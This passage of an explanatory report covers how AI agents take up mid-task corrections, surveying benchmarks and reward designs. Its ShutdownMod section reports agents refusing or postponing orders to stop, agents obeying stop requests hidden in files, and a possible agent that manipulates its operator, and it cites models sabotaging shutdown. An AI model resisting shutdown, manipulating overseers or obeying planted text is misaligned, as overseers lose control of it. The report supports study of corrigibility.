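# Training AI agents to accept and act on correction in the middle of a task

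## What must an agent do to act on a correction in the middle of a task?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system, and reading what they return. A mid-task correction is a message sent during a run that tells the agent its course is wrong or that it should change or stop. For example, the person who set the task may see that the agent is working on the wrong file or contacting the wrong customer, and tell it so. The overseer is the person or system entitled to send corrections.

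Such messages are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public software projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they pushed back after the agent had handed control to them, which meant correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The developers had all opted in to logging, and a language model classified the pushback, so the figures are estimates for a group of early adopters.

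Proposals to make agents better at using corrections rely mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback and on training in self-monitoring. Few studies have tested such a proposal as a whole. Related experiments often use the term "correction" for different parts of the process of acting on one, so those parts should be separated before looking at any results.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a message for the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide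 for developers who build on its agent Claude Code, gives a small example in which a user wants some failing tests fixed. The model runs the tests and reads three failures, opens two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. The full record of the messages, tool calls and results in such a run, in order, is called its trajectory.

Each new prompt in this cycle begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a correction is added to the end of a text that still contains the wrong assumption and every action based on it. The model has to work out which parts no longer hold. In very long runs, the harness eventually replaces the text with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and presumably an early correction too.

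### Channels for a correction

The most obvious way to correct an agent is to send it a message. In Claude Code, a user can type while the agent works, but the model reads the message only after the running tool calls finish, before its next step. If someone sends a correction during a slow, destructive command, the model therefore reads it after the command has done its damage.

Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. The harness does the stopping, so the model's dispositions hardly matter until work resumes. If the user types "stop" instead, the model receives it as text, and whether the agent stops depends on how the model responds.

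Refused approval is a third channel for correction. A harness can pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. The person may refuse, give a reason, or propose something else. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the user turns down a deletion and asks for a compressed archive of the files instead. The model receives the refusal as text in place of the tool's result. Anthropic reports that the model then typically tries a different approach or explains that it could not proceed. A different approach could mean creating the archive, but it could also mean deleting the same files with another command. The person can also edit the request before approving it. The model then sees the result but isn't told about the change, so the action is corrected without giving the model a correction to learn from.

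A supervising model can correct the agent in place of a person. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, and a different supervisor could state its objections in messages. Finally, a tool error can alert the agent to a problem, such as a failing test or an account that does not exist. The error has no authority over the agent, but it is evidence that something is wrong, and the agent has to find out what.

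### The wrong account

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a travel company asks an agent to cancel all the bookings of a customer named Anna Berg, but the company has two customers with that name. In steps 1 to 7, the agent searches for the name, opens the first account in the results, lists its bookings and reads the cancellation rules. It then starts making changes.

| Step | What the agent does | What undoing it would take |
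|---|---|---|
| 8 | Cancels a hotel room | Reinstating the room, if it is still free |
| 9 | Cancels a flight | Buying a new ticket, perhaps at a higher price |
| 10 | Refunds both payments to the customer's card | Charging the card again, with her consent |
| 11 | Emails her a confirmation | Nothing can; a second email can only explain the first |

At step 12 the agent is about to cancel a hire car when the employee writes: "That's the wrong account. I meant the Anna Berg in Leeds."

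The agent has to recognize that the message is a correction, not an additional task. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022), which describes robots built to respond to spoken corrections, shows how small the difference can be. "Pick up a box from the blue table" is a new task if it follows a similar order about the white table, but it replaces that order if it begins with "actually". The robots' system checked for a short list of such words and then checked whether the new utterance resembled the speaker's last one, because a sentence like "Wait for me to give you the block" contains a listed word but corrects nothing. A language model doesn't need a word list, but it still faces the ambiguity. If the employee had written only "Cancel the bookings of the Anna Berg in Leeds", an agent might reasonably have cancelled the bookings in both accounts.

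The agent also has to decide whether the sender is entitled to correct it. Here the employee clearly is, because they set the task. But the agent could also find the same words in the notes field of a booking that it reads through a tool. If someone planted them there to pose as an instruction, that is a prompt injection. Even if a colleague left them in good faith, they are information to check, not an order. The format of the prompt helps somewhat in identifying the source. Codex labels messages with roles that rank from system through developer and user down to assistant, and it marks tool output as a separate kind of item. In the message stream of Anthropic's developer kit, one message type covers both tool results and whatever a user types during the run, so that label alone does not identify the sender.

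The agent must next judge what the message implies. "Wrong account" casts doubt on the agent's choice to open the first search result and on everything that depended on that choice. The cancellation rules and the goal of cancelling Anna Berg's bookings still apply. The employee could also be mistaken, and checking the address on each account might settle it. *AgentHabit* (2026), which categorizes how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a category for this kind of recheck. It distinguishes between a check with a tool, a fresh check by hand, a check that the agent claims but does not show, and no visible check.

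Then the agent must change the plan. It should leave the hire car alone, repair the first account as far as it can, tell the employee what it cannot repair, and only then turn to Leeds. Thierauf and colleagues gave their robots a fixed procedure for handling corrections. The robot halts and compares the current state of its surroundings with the state the new goal requires. Where the two conflict, the robot makes reversing the old effect a separate goal and plans for that before it begins the new instruction. The procedure assumes that effects are reversible, but Thierauf and colleagues concede that some are not: "something communicated cannot be un-communicated". The email at step 11 cannot be reversed for this reason.

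The harness offers little help with steps 8 to 11. Claude Code copies files before editing them and can restore the copies, but Anthropic states that no such checkpoint exists for actions on remote systems like databases. A booking system is also a remote system, so the agent can undo its work there only by taking further actions. Some of these, such as buying a flight or charging a card, are serious enough that the agent ought to ask first.

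### Apologising without changing course

Suppose the agent answers, "You're right, I'm sorry, I was in the wrong account." It then opens the Leeds account, cancels the bookings there and reports success. It has noticed the message, trusted the right person and understood which account she meant. But the other Anna Berg still has no hotel room or flight, because the agent never restored the bookings it cancelled by mistake. In a more basic failure, the agent apologises but then cancels the hire car in the wrong account, because its next tool call still uses the old account number.

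In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents partway through their tasks. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a new starting point. According to the paper, an agent that fails here may acknowledge the update but leave the old starting point in the map's "From" field, then base its final answer on the wrong route.

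Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, measured how often models acknowledge a correction and how often they act on it, though in plain dialogue without tools. They gave two Gemini 2.5 models an ambiguous request, clarified it later, and had a model judge the outcome. In coding tasks the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time and revised their behaviour 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks they revised more often than they acknowledged, at 94.3% against 84.0%. So an agent can also change course without acknowledging the correction, which in the example would serve the first Anna Berg much better than an acknowledgement without a change.

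Lin and colleagues suspect that models patch an existing answer when they should rebuild it. In a small follow-up, they told the models to discard earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the judge found no traces of the old interpretation. This fits their suspicion, but rewriting a text is easier than rearranging a customer's holiday. An agent with tools may still have four completed actions to deal with after it has discarded all its assumptions.

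### Three different aims

People say that an agent "learns from corrections" when they mean quite different things.

One aim is to use past corrections as training data. The travel company saves the failed trajectory with the employee's message, collects thousands of similar examples, and uses them to train a model to check for duplicate names before opening an account. The new model may make this mistake less often, but that does not show that it will respond better when somebody corrects it. Thierauf and colleagues make a similar distinction in robotics between reinforcement learning that shapes one behaviour over many corrections and their own system, which repairs the robot's understanding immediately.

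Another aim is for the agent to use a new correction within the current run. The correction enters the prompt and should change the agent's next actions, while the model's parameters stay the same. Zou and colleagues test this with "informational" interruptions, which supply something the agent needs for its task and do not invalidate its progress. Even an agent that aimed only to finish the task would have good reason to use them.

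The remaining aim is for the agent to accept a stop, or a new goal, that defeats its current one. Suppose the employee had written: "Stop. The customer wants to keep her bookings." This message cancels the task instead of helping the agent complete it. Corrigibility is the disposition not to resist when an overseer corrects, changes or stops the agent, even when that conflicts with its current goal. In experiments, a high score on following helpful updates is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to an order to give up.

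### How training could produce the behaviour

Before any of the methods below, a language model goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce example responses. Developers might write or collect trajectories in which an agent handles the wrong-account message well, then adjust the model's parameters to make similar responses more probable. This shows the model directly what to do, but the result depends on what the demonstrators happened to show, and a stock apology may be easier to copy than the repair that follows it.

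In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts of its own, and training shifts it towards behaviour that earns a high score, called the reward. Developers could build a simulated booking system, send the correction at a different step each time, and have a program check at the end which bookings exist. The model may learn repairs that no demonstrator thought of, but it may also learn unwanted ways to score well, since the reward reflects only what its designers chose to measure.

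Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on human judgements. Typically, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward for far more attempts than people could read. RLHF suits questions that a program cannot easily check, such as whether the agent was right to ask before buying a new flight. But raters can judge only what they see, so if they read the closing message and never look at the bookings, they may prefer a response with a gracious apology over one that better fixed the problem. They may also like being told they are right, which would reward sycophancy (agreeing with a person against the evidence).

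Metacognitive training teaches a model to monitor its own reasoning, confidence and progress, and to adjust its course. An agent with this habit might have noticed, before opening anything, that its search had returned two Anna Bergs. Metacognitive pre-training aims to build the same habit earlier, by adding examples of self-monitoring to the text the model learns from before fine-tuning. Neither method guarantees that the model will accept correction from someone else. With all of these methods, an agent that learned the behaviour on a booking system may also need it on a payment system. Researchers can test whether the behaviour carries over by using a held-out tool, one that they keep out of training.

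### Uptake and false acceptance

Uptake is the share of valid corrections that the agent carries out in its later actions. Acknowledging a correction does not count as uptake. False acceptance is acting on a correction that is mistaken or comes from someone not entitled to give it.

Neither uptake nor the false acceptance rate is much use on its own. Suppose a test contains 100 valid corrections and 100 bad ones, some of them honest mistakes and some forged. An agent that obeys every message has perfect uptake but also accepts all 100 bad corrections, while one that ignores every message has a false acceptance rate of zero because it never accepts any correction. If a developer reports only 95% uptake, readers can't tell whether the agent recognises valid corrections or accepts almost any correction it receives.

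Current agents can damage correct work when they are wrongly blamed for a problem. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a correct result and then falsely blamed that result for a later problem. Among the 14 models they ran in Claude Code, the worst damaged its correct work in 60.06% of runs. They scored whether an agent accepted the blame separately from the harm it did, which they measured by replaying later events against the state the agent left behind. Some agents accepted the blame but left the work intact, and others damaged it without accepting the blame, so an agent's words are a poor guide to whether it has acted on a false correction, just as they are for a valid one.

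In these tasks, the agent cannot access the facts that would refute the accusation, so it should leave its work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence. It is not obvious how either rate should count this pause. If the agent stops at step 12 and asks the employee to confirm the address in Leeds, it has not yet carried out or refused the correction, so a fair test would have to wait for its next action. Pausing also risks losing the hotel room to someone else.

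## How often do agents fail to act on corrections?

Published failure rates range from zero to more than 80%, mostly because researchers test agents on very different tasks. Some researchers change the request partway through a web task and count a failure whenever the agent ends with the wrong result, even if it accepted the change at once and then got lost on the website. Others ask the agent only to improve its answer to a question, or only to stop. Stopping takes almost no skill, so a failure to stop is easier to interpret than a failed web task.

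### Changed requests in web tasks

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench (April 2026) from 165 web tasks on five kinds of site: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and a system for managing online shops. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each task as a flawed first request followed by a message that corrected it. The message could add a missing detail, revise a wrong one or retract a requirement the user did not need. Together, the request and the message meant the same as the original task, so the original answer key still applied. The researchers reviewed the messages to check that an agent could not solve the task without them.

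They first let each model work on the flawed request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed that run, inserted the message after 60% of those actions, and let the model continue.

Their success curve, SR(k), gives the share of tasks that an agent completes within k actions of the interruption:

SR(k) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

Here N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent needs after the interruption to complete task i. The bracketed term equals 1 if τᵢ is at most k and 0 otherwise, so a task the agent never completes adds nothing. When the message added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks by k = 10 and 55% by k = 30, so the 20 extra actions gained only about eight tasks. The other models' curves also flatten at around ten actions, so an agent that has not adapted by then usually never does.

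The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed with the message and, in brackets, without it. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Zou and colleagues publish for each pair of runs. Two captions in their appendix swap the labels for tasks won and lost, but the main text's description matches the plotted curves.

| Model | Detail added | Detail revised | Detail retracted |
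|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

The results for revised details are the clearest evidence of whether models used the correction. Hardly any model succeeded without the message, so a model that succeeded with it almost certainly used it. Even with the message, the best model failed 46% of these tasks and the worst failed 82%.

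The results for retractions are harder to interpret. Opus completed 30% of those tasks without learning that a requirement had been dropped, so some of the messages were not essential, and its 52% score overstates how often it used them. The interruptions may also have caused some failures. Mistral completed 21 of the retraction tasks without the message but failed 10 of those when it received the message. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent does not always act the same way when it repeats a task.

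Zou and colleagues did not test how many of the 165 tasks each model completes when the user gives the full, correct request at the start. If Opus would complete 60% of them that way, the interruption lowers its completion rate only slightly and most of its failures come from the difficulty of the websites, but if it would complete 90%, the interruption lowers the rate a great deal. They conclude that handling interruptions "remains a persistent bottleneck", which may be true, but their results cannot establish it without that comparison.

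As a rough substitute, another of their experiments spread the repairs over three messages, so that after the last one the agent again knew everything in the original task. Opus completed 42% of the tasks this way, compared with 52% to 55% after a single message. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral also did worse with three messages, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well as before. This suggests that some models do worse when they receive a request in pieces, though the first requests in this experiment also contained more faults. Zou and colleagues also interpret DeepSeek's drop from 21.21% after the second message to 20.61% after the third as a failure to integrate later updates, but that is a difference of only one task.

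It is unclear whether late corrections are harder to act on than early ones. According to the paper's appendix, weaker models do worse the later the correction arrives. However, in its table, Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results on every website at three of the four positions, down to the decimal, and Qwen and Mistral share another full row. These matches look like copying errors.

When a Claude model failed an added-detail task both with and without the message, it wrote more after receiving the message than it had without it. For Haiku, the increase averaged about 2,600 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agents therefore seem more likely to have struggled to use the new detail than to have ignored the user.

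### Near-perfect feedback

A correction can fail because it is unclear or wrong, or because the model uses it poorly. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out bad feedback. They gave five models questions with known answers in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When a model answered wrongly, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake using the correct answer and, for some tests, the full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The first model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view.

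Jiang and colleagues estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received, allowing for poor feedback, and compared the results with this target. Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% short, a gap of only a few problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the best models finished 3% to 8% short.

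Results depended heavily on the type of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest in the study, became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers. But no model exceeded 20% accuracy, even after ten rounds, on problems that applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic to ordinary decimal numbers.

OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that Claude never solved on four of the tests. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the test and the version of Claude, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but the term suggests a stubbornness that the experiment cannot show. On a trivia question, the filter withholds the fact the model is missing, so a model could understand the feedback perfectly and still not know the answer.

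The multiple-choice failures are harder to excuse because models could have found the right answer by eliminating each option the feedback rejected. Instead, they often returned to the same one or two wrong options, round after round.

Several obvious explanations failed when Jiang and colleagues tested them:

- **Overconfidence.** Models that assigned high probability to their first answer were no less likely to end up correct.
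- **Familiarity.** Questions about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages were neither easier nor harder to correct, in any consistent way.
- **Long reasoning.** The number of steps that a problem required had little to do with whether the model remained wrong.
- **Bad questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone cannot be responsible.

More varied answers helped somewhat. Jiang and colleagues slightly raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, in each round. This alone had almost no effect. When they also had the model produce 25 answers per round and discarded any it had already tried, accuracy rose but remained below the target. They considered further training the most promising remedy but lacked the resources to test it on models of this size.

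### A newer model and real complaints

The newest models in that study date from early 2025. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested a newer one, Gemini 3 Flash, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. As in the previous study, the models revised single answers and did not use tools.

The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert errors into them. The model reversed a cause and its effect, dropped an essential detail, swapped a name or number, or flipped a logical condition. In one example, it removed the condition that limited a database deletion command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. The same model then wrote a short, casual correction, like one a user might type, explaining how to fix the error. Gemini and Qwen revised each faulty answer twice, once with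 the correction and once with only an instruction to improve the answer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after filtering out those that reflected only personal taste. The table shows how often the revised answer fixed the problem.

| Model and data | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
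| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

For Qwen on planted errors, the paper's running text gives lower figures, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the benefit is large either way.

Gemini's 95.6% overstates how often it acts on corrections, because it would have fixed most of those errors without help. When it revised alone, it left about 274 of the 2,000 planted errors in place, and the correction led it to fix 205 of these, or roughly three quarters. With real complaints the share was similar, 215 of about 300. So when a large model needs a correction, it still seems to fail to use it about a quarter of the time. Qwen failed much more often, and real complaints led it to fix only 274 of the roughly 740 answers that it could not fix alone.

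The models fixed fewer errors when corrections were vaguer. In a smaller sample of planted errors, Gemini fixed 92.8% of them when the user named the problem without giving the solution, and 89.7% when the user said only that the answer was wrong. Qwen's rates fell further, to 65.9% and 59.5%.

The figures for real complaints are much less certain than those for planted errors. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. The researchers measured its agreement with human decisions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints.

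The same judge did worse when it had to choose between two revisions. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem with the correction but not without it, the judge preferred the fixed answer 55% of the time for planted errors and 34% of the time for real complaints. It apparently favored the stylistic improvements that models tend to make when they aren't told what is wrong. A study that relies on such comparisons could therefore miss corrections that the model successfully carried out.

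Gemini 3 Flash left fewer than 5% of the answers unfixed when it received an exact correction, while Opus 4.5 failed almost half of the web tasks in which a user revised a detail. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that accepting a correction is often easier than carrying it through a long task with tools.

### Orders to stop

An agent told to stop does not need to make a new plan. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to turn any recorded agent run into a test of whether a model obeys an order to stop. The researchers cut the run at some point, add a request to stop, and record how the model responds.

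The researchers drew 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which contains programming problems from real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks for agents; and SWE-chat, which contains developer sessions. The six requests included a plain "Stop now, please" and notices that the task had been cancelled, that an emergency needed the computing resources, or that the agent had nearly used up its token budget. They planned to give each request to each of seven models at ten points in every run, for a total of 63,000 tests.

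The agent could stop, postpone stopping or refuse. Before choosing, it could ask the program running the test to check the request's digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. The program blocked any other command, so the tests recorded what agents tried to do without letting them do it.

Agents rarely defied these requests. They postponed, refused or tried to continue working in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was second at 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

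Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature check, so the agent had no way to confirm who had sent the request. On Terminal-Bench, the reported failure rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Fable 5. However, a reply that neither stopped nor continued the task counted as a failure only in the runs without the check. The next table shows how often each model actually stopped on Terminal-Bench, which is a fairer comparison. Its last column comes from a separate test, where stopping is a false acceptance because the researchers hid the stop request inside a file or query result that the agent read.

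| Model | Stopped, check available | Stopped, no check | Stopped by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

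On this measure, Fable 5 still stops less often without the check, but the drop is from 94% to 77%. DeepSeek, by contrast, stops far more often without it. One possible reason is that the check complicated the required reply format, which gave DeepSeek more ways to get it wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed the operator, but it also obeyed 26 of the 32 hidden requests. Qwen obeyed none of the hidden requests, but it often ignored the operator's requests too. The hidden-request test used only one wording and 32 attempts per model, so small differences between models mean little.

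The researchers also gave 19 models the plain stop request on SWE-bench, without a signature check and with one attempt at each of 50 tasks. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped every time. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44% of the tasks and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%, so even a recently released model may not stop. These rates are rough, since DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 8% of the time here but 18% in another 50 attempts with the same request.

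### Unable, unsure or unwilling

The messages in InterruptBench helped the agent finish its task, so its failures there probably reflect a lack of ability. Many of the failures that Biyani and colleagues recorded have explanations other than unwillingness, though an agent that does not stop when told to may seem unwilling.

A classifier labelled the reasons that agents gave for not complying. In 39% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the available check before dismissing the request. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but then selected the command for postponing. This confusion explains much of the worst result on SWE-chat, where Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain stop requests. In nearly half of the labelled failures for that request,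 the agent agreed to it but chose the wrong command. Kimi K3 misread the warning about its token budget as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Other agents understood the request but put the task first. Kimi once confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed stopping because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Responses that put the task first, or said it was nearly finished, made up about a quarter to a third of the failures in each of the three sources. They were roughly 0.2% of all responses on SWE-bench, 0.5% on SWE-chat and 1% on Terminal-Bench. Many other agents continued without giving a reason. If all of them also preferred the task to stopping, the shares rise to about 0.6%, 0.6% and 1.9%. These estimates apply only when a signature check is available, and an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

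On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the run to 1.2% in the last. Agents also claimed more often towards the end that the work was nearly finished, which fits the idea that some are reluctant to leave a task incomplete. The failure rate did not rise on Terminal-Bench, because Qwen was most suspicious of the requests at the beginning.

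Failure rates could be higher outside a test, because models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and the benchmark runs were easy to recognise. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, and their scores averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. SWE-chat averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to transcripts of real use. SWE-chat's 1.4% failure rate is therefore somewhat more credible as a guide to ordinary work, although the scores do not measure whether the tested agents themselves recognised that they were being evaluated.

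Biyani and colleagues' method also starts scoring agents only when the request arrives, so, as they point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would earn a perfect score. They cite *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), in which some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

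## How can a reward teach an agent to use corrections?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so a developer who wants an agent to use corrections must first decide what to score. The easiest choice is the final result. The developer gives the model a task, tells it when it goes wrong, and rewards it if the work ends well. The developer doesn't reward using corrections directly, but if using them helps, the runs in which the model does so will score higher on average, and training will make such runs more common.

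### Rewarding the final result

Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2025), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, trained two small Llama models in this way on writing tasks with strict rules. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with exactly four words, ending in "first". An automatic critic, usually a simple program, scored each answer from 0 to 1 and reported which rule it broke. The model then received the criticism and tried again, making up to four attempts per task during training.

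The reward for the whole session was the best score that any attempt received:

r = max(s₀, s₁, …, s_K)

Here sᵢ is the score of attempt i. Bezalel and colleagues chose the maximum because the system returns only the best attempt. Suppose the task calls for six words and the model writes two, then five, then three. The system returns the five-word answer, and the poor last attempt does not lower the reward.

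They also trained a control model on the same scores, but with one attempt per task and no criticism. At test time every model received criticism and had the same number of attempts, 10 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3. On the tasks used in training, Llama 3 succeeded 86.3% of the time before any training, 87.6% after the control training and 92.8% after training with criticism. The figures for Llama 2 were 68.8%, 71.4% and 73.7%. When a single model learned all five tasks at once, the control matched or beat the model trained with criticism on the first attempt but fell behind on later ones. This suggests that training with criticism improved how the models revised, not just how well they wrote.

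An agent with tools usually can't keep its best attempt and discard the others. If the travel company's agent cancels the wrong flight on its first attempt and gets everything right on its third, a reward based only on the best attempt ignores the cancelled flight. The reward would have to score the final state of the bookings, and probably subtract something for harm along the way.

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) gave a small mathematics model between one and five attempts at each of 8,000 questions. After a wrong answer, they told it only that the answer was wrong and how many attempts remained. A correct answer on any attempt earned +1, a wrong answer in the required format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. The model could therefore experiment on early attempts without losing reward, provided a later attempt succeeded.

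With a second attempt at test time, this model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 52.5%. The accuracy of a control model trained with single attempts rose only from 42.3% to 43.2%. In a dialogue printed by Chung and colleagues, the trained model considers both 140/3 and 14, answers 140/3, and switches to 14 when told its answer is wrong. That is a sensible response, but the message only had to rule out one of two candidates. A correction such as "That's the wrong account" gives an agent more information and requires it to do much more.

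*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) used much richer feedback. In this method, developed at Google DeepMind, a "teacher" model sees the solution or the results of hidden tests and guides a "student" model without revealing the answer. The teacher can be the same model as the student because it needs only extra information, not extra skill. The student earns a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise.

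Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on dialogues about competition mathematics and compared it with two controls, one trained by reinforcement learning on single answers and the other by supervised fine-tuning on solutions. All three improved about equally on the first attempt, but only the dialogue-trained model extended its lead over the untrained model as the conversation continued. With similar training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. *MulFeRL* (2026) also describes training over several rounds of verbal feedback and reports accuracy after each revision.

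Accuracy over several attempts can rise even if a model ignores all feedback. A model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in four independent attempts 59% of the time. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* by giving open-weight models up to ten attempts at problems in mathematics, programming, linguistics and grid puzzles. The models saw either a teacher's comments or only their own earlier attempts. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 percentage points without comments and by 36.9 points with comments from each model's best teacher. Across the four tests, retrying alone achieved 43% to 56% of the gain made with the best teacher. Cupiał and colleagues picked that teacher after seeing the results, so ordinary feedback would probably account for a smaller part of the improvement.

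The control models in the training experiments had as many attempts as the trained ones, so extra attempts alone cannot explain the difference. But training with several attempts may teach a model to vary its answers, which makes one of them more likely to be right even if the model hasn't learned to use the criticism. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the trained model the same number of attempts and replacing the criticism with "try again".

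Cupiał and colleagues found that the gain from feedback depended more on which model received the comments than on which model wrote them, which is a good reason to train the receiving model. GPT-OSS-120B began ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tests, but it usually gained less from feedback and finished behind. Skill at using feedback therefore seems partly separate from skill on the first attempt, and a developer who trains only for the first attempt may not get a model that uses feedback well.

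### Rewarding uptake

A reward for the final result also penalises an agent that accepts a correction and then fails for another reason. For example, a web agent that typed a corrected starting point into a map but then failed to navigate the website would receive the same reward of zero as one that kept the old starting point.

The alternative is to reward the agent for using corrections, and RLHF is one way to score this. The following version of RLHF for trajectories is only a proposal, and none of the training experiments in this section tests it.

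1. The developers run the agent on simulated tasks, pause it at a random step and insert a correction.
2. They let the agent continue from that point several times. The continuations share the same history, so they differ only in what the agent did after the correction.
3. Raters compare two continuations and choose the one that better carries out the correction.
4. A reward model learns to give the preferred continuation a higher score.
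5. The agent practises on new interrupted tasks, and the reward model's scores serve as the reward.

For step 4, developers commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring continuation A to continuation B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

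In the wrong-account example, continuation A might leave the hire car alone, reinstate the hotel room, and ask the employee before buying a new flight. Continuation B might apologise warmly and start cancelling bookings in the Leeds account. To choose well between them, raters need to see the bookings in both accounts before and after the correction, and every tool call in between. They should then check whether the agent stopped acting on the old assumption, what it repaired, whether it reported what it couldn't, and whether it resumed the right task.

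A program can check some of these things more cheaply than a person, such as whether the hire car is still booked and whether any later tool call used the old account number. It can't easily determine whether the agent should have bought a flight at twice the original price without permission, so a sensible design would use the program for the factual checks and raters for such judgements. The training tasks would also need some bad corrections, because otherwise an agent that obeys every message could earn the highest score.

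### Learning from written feedback

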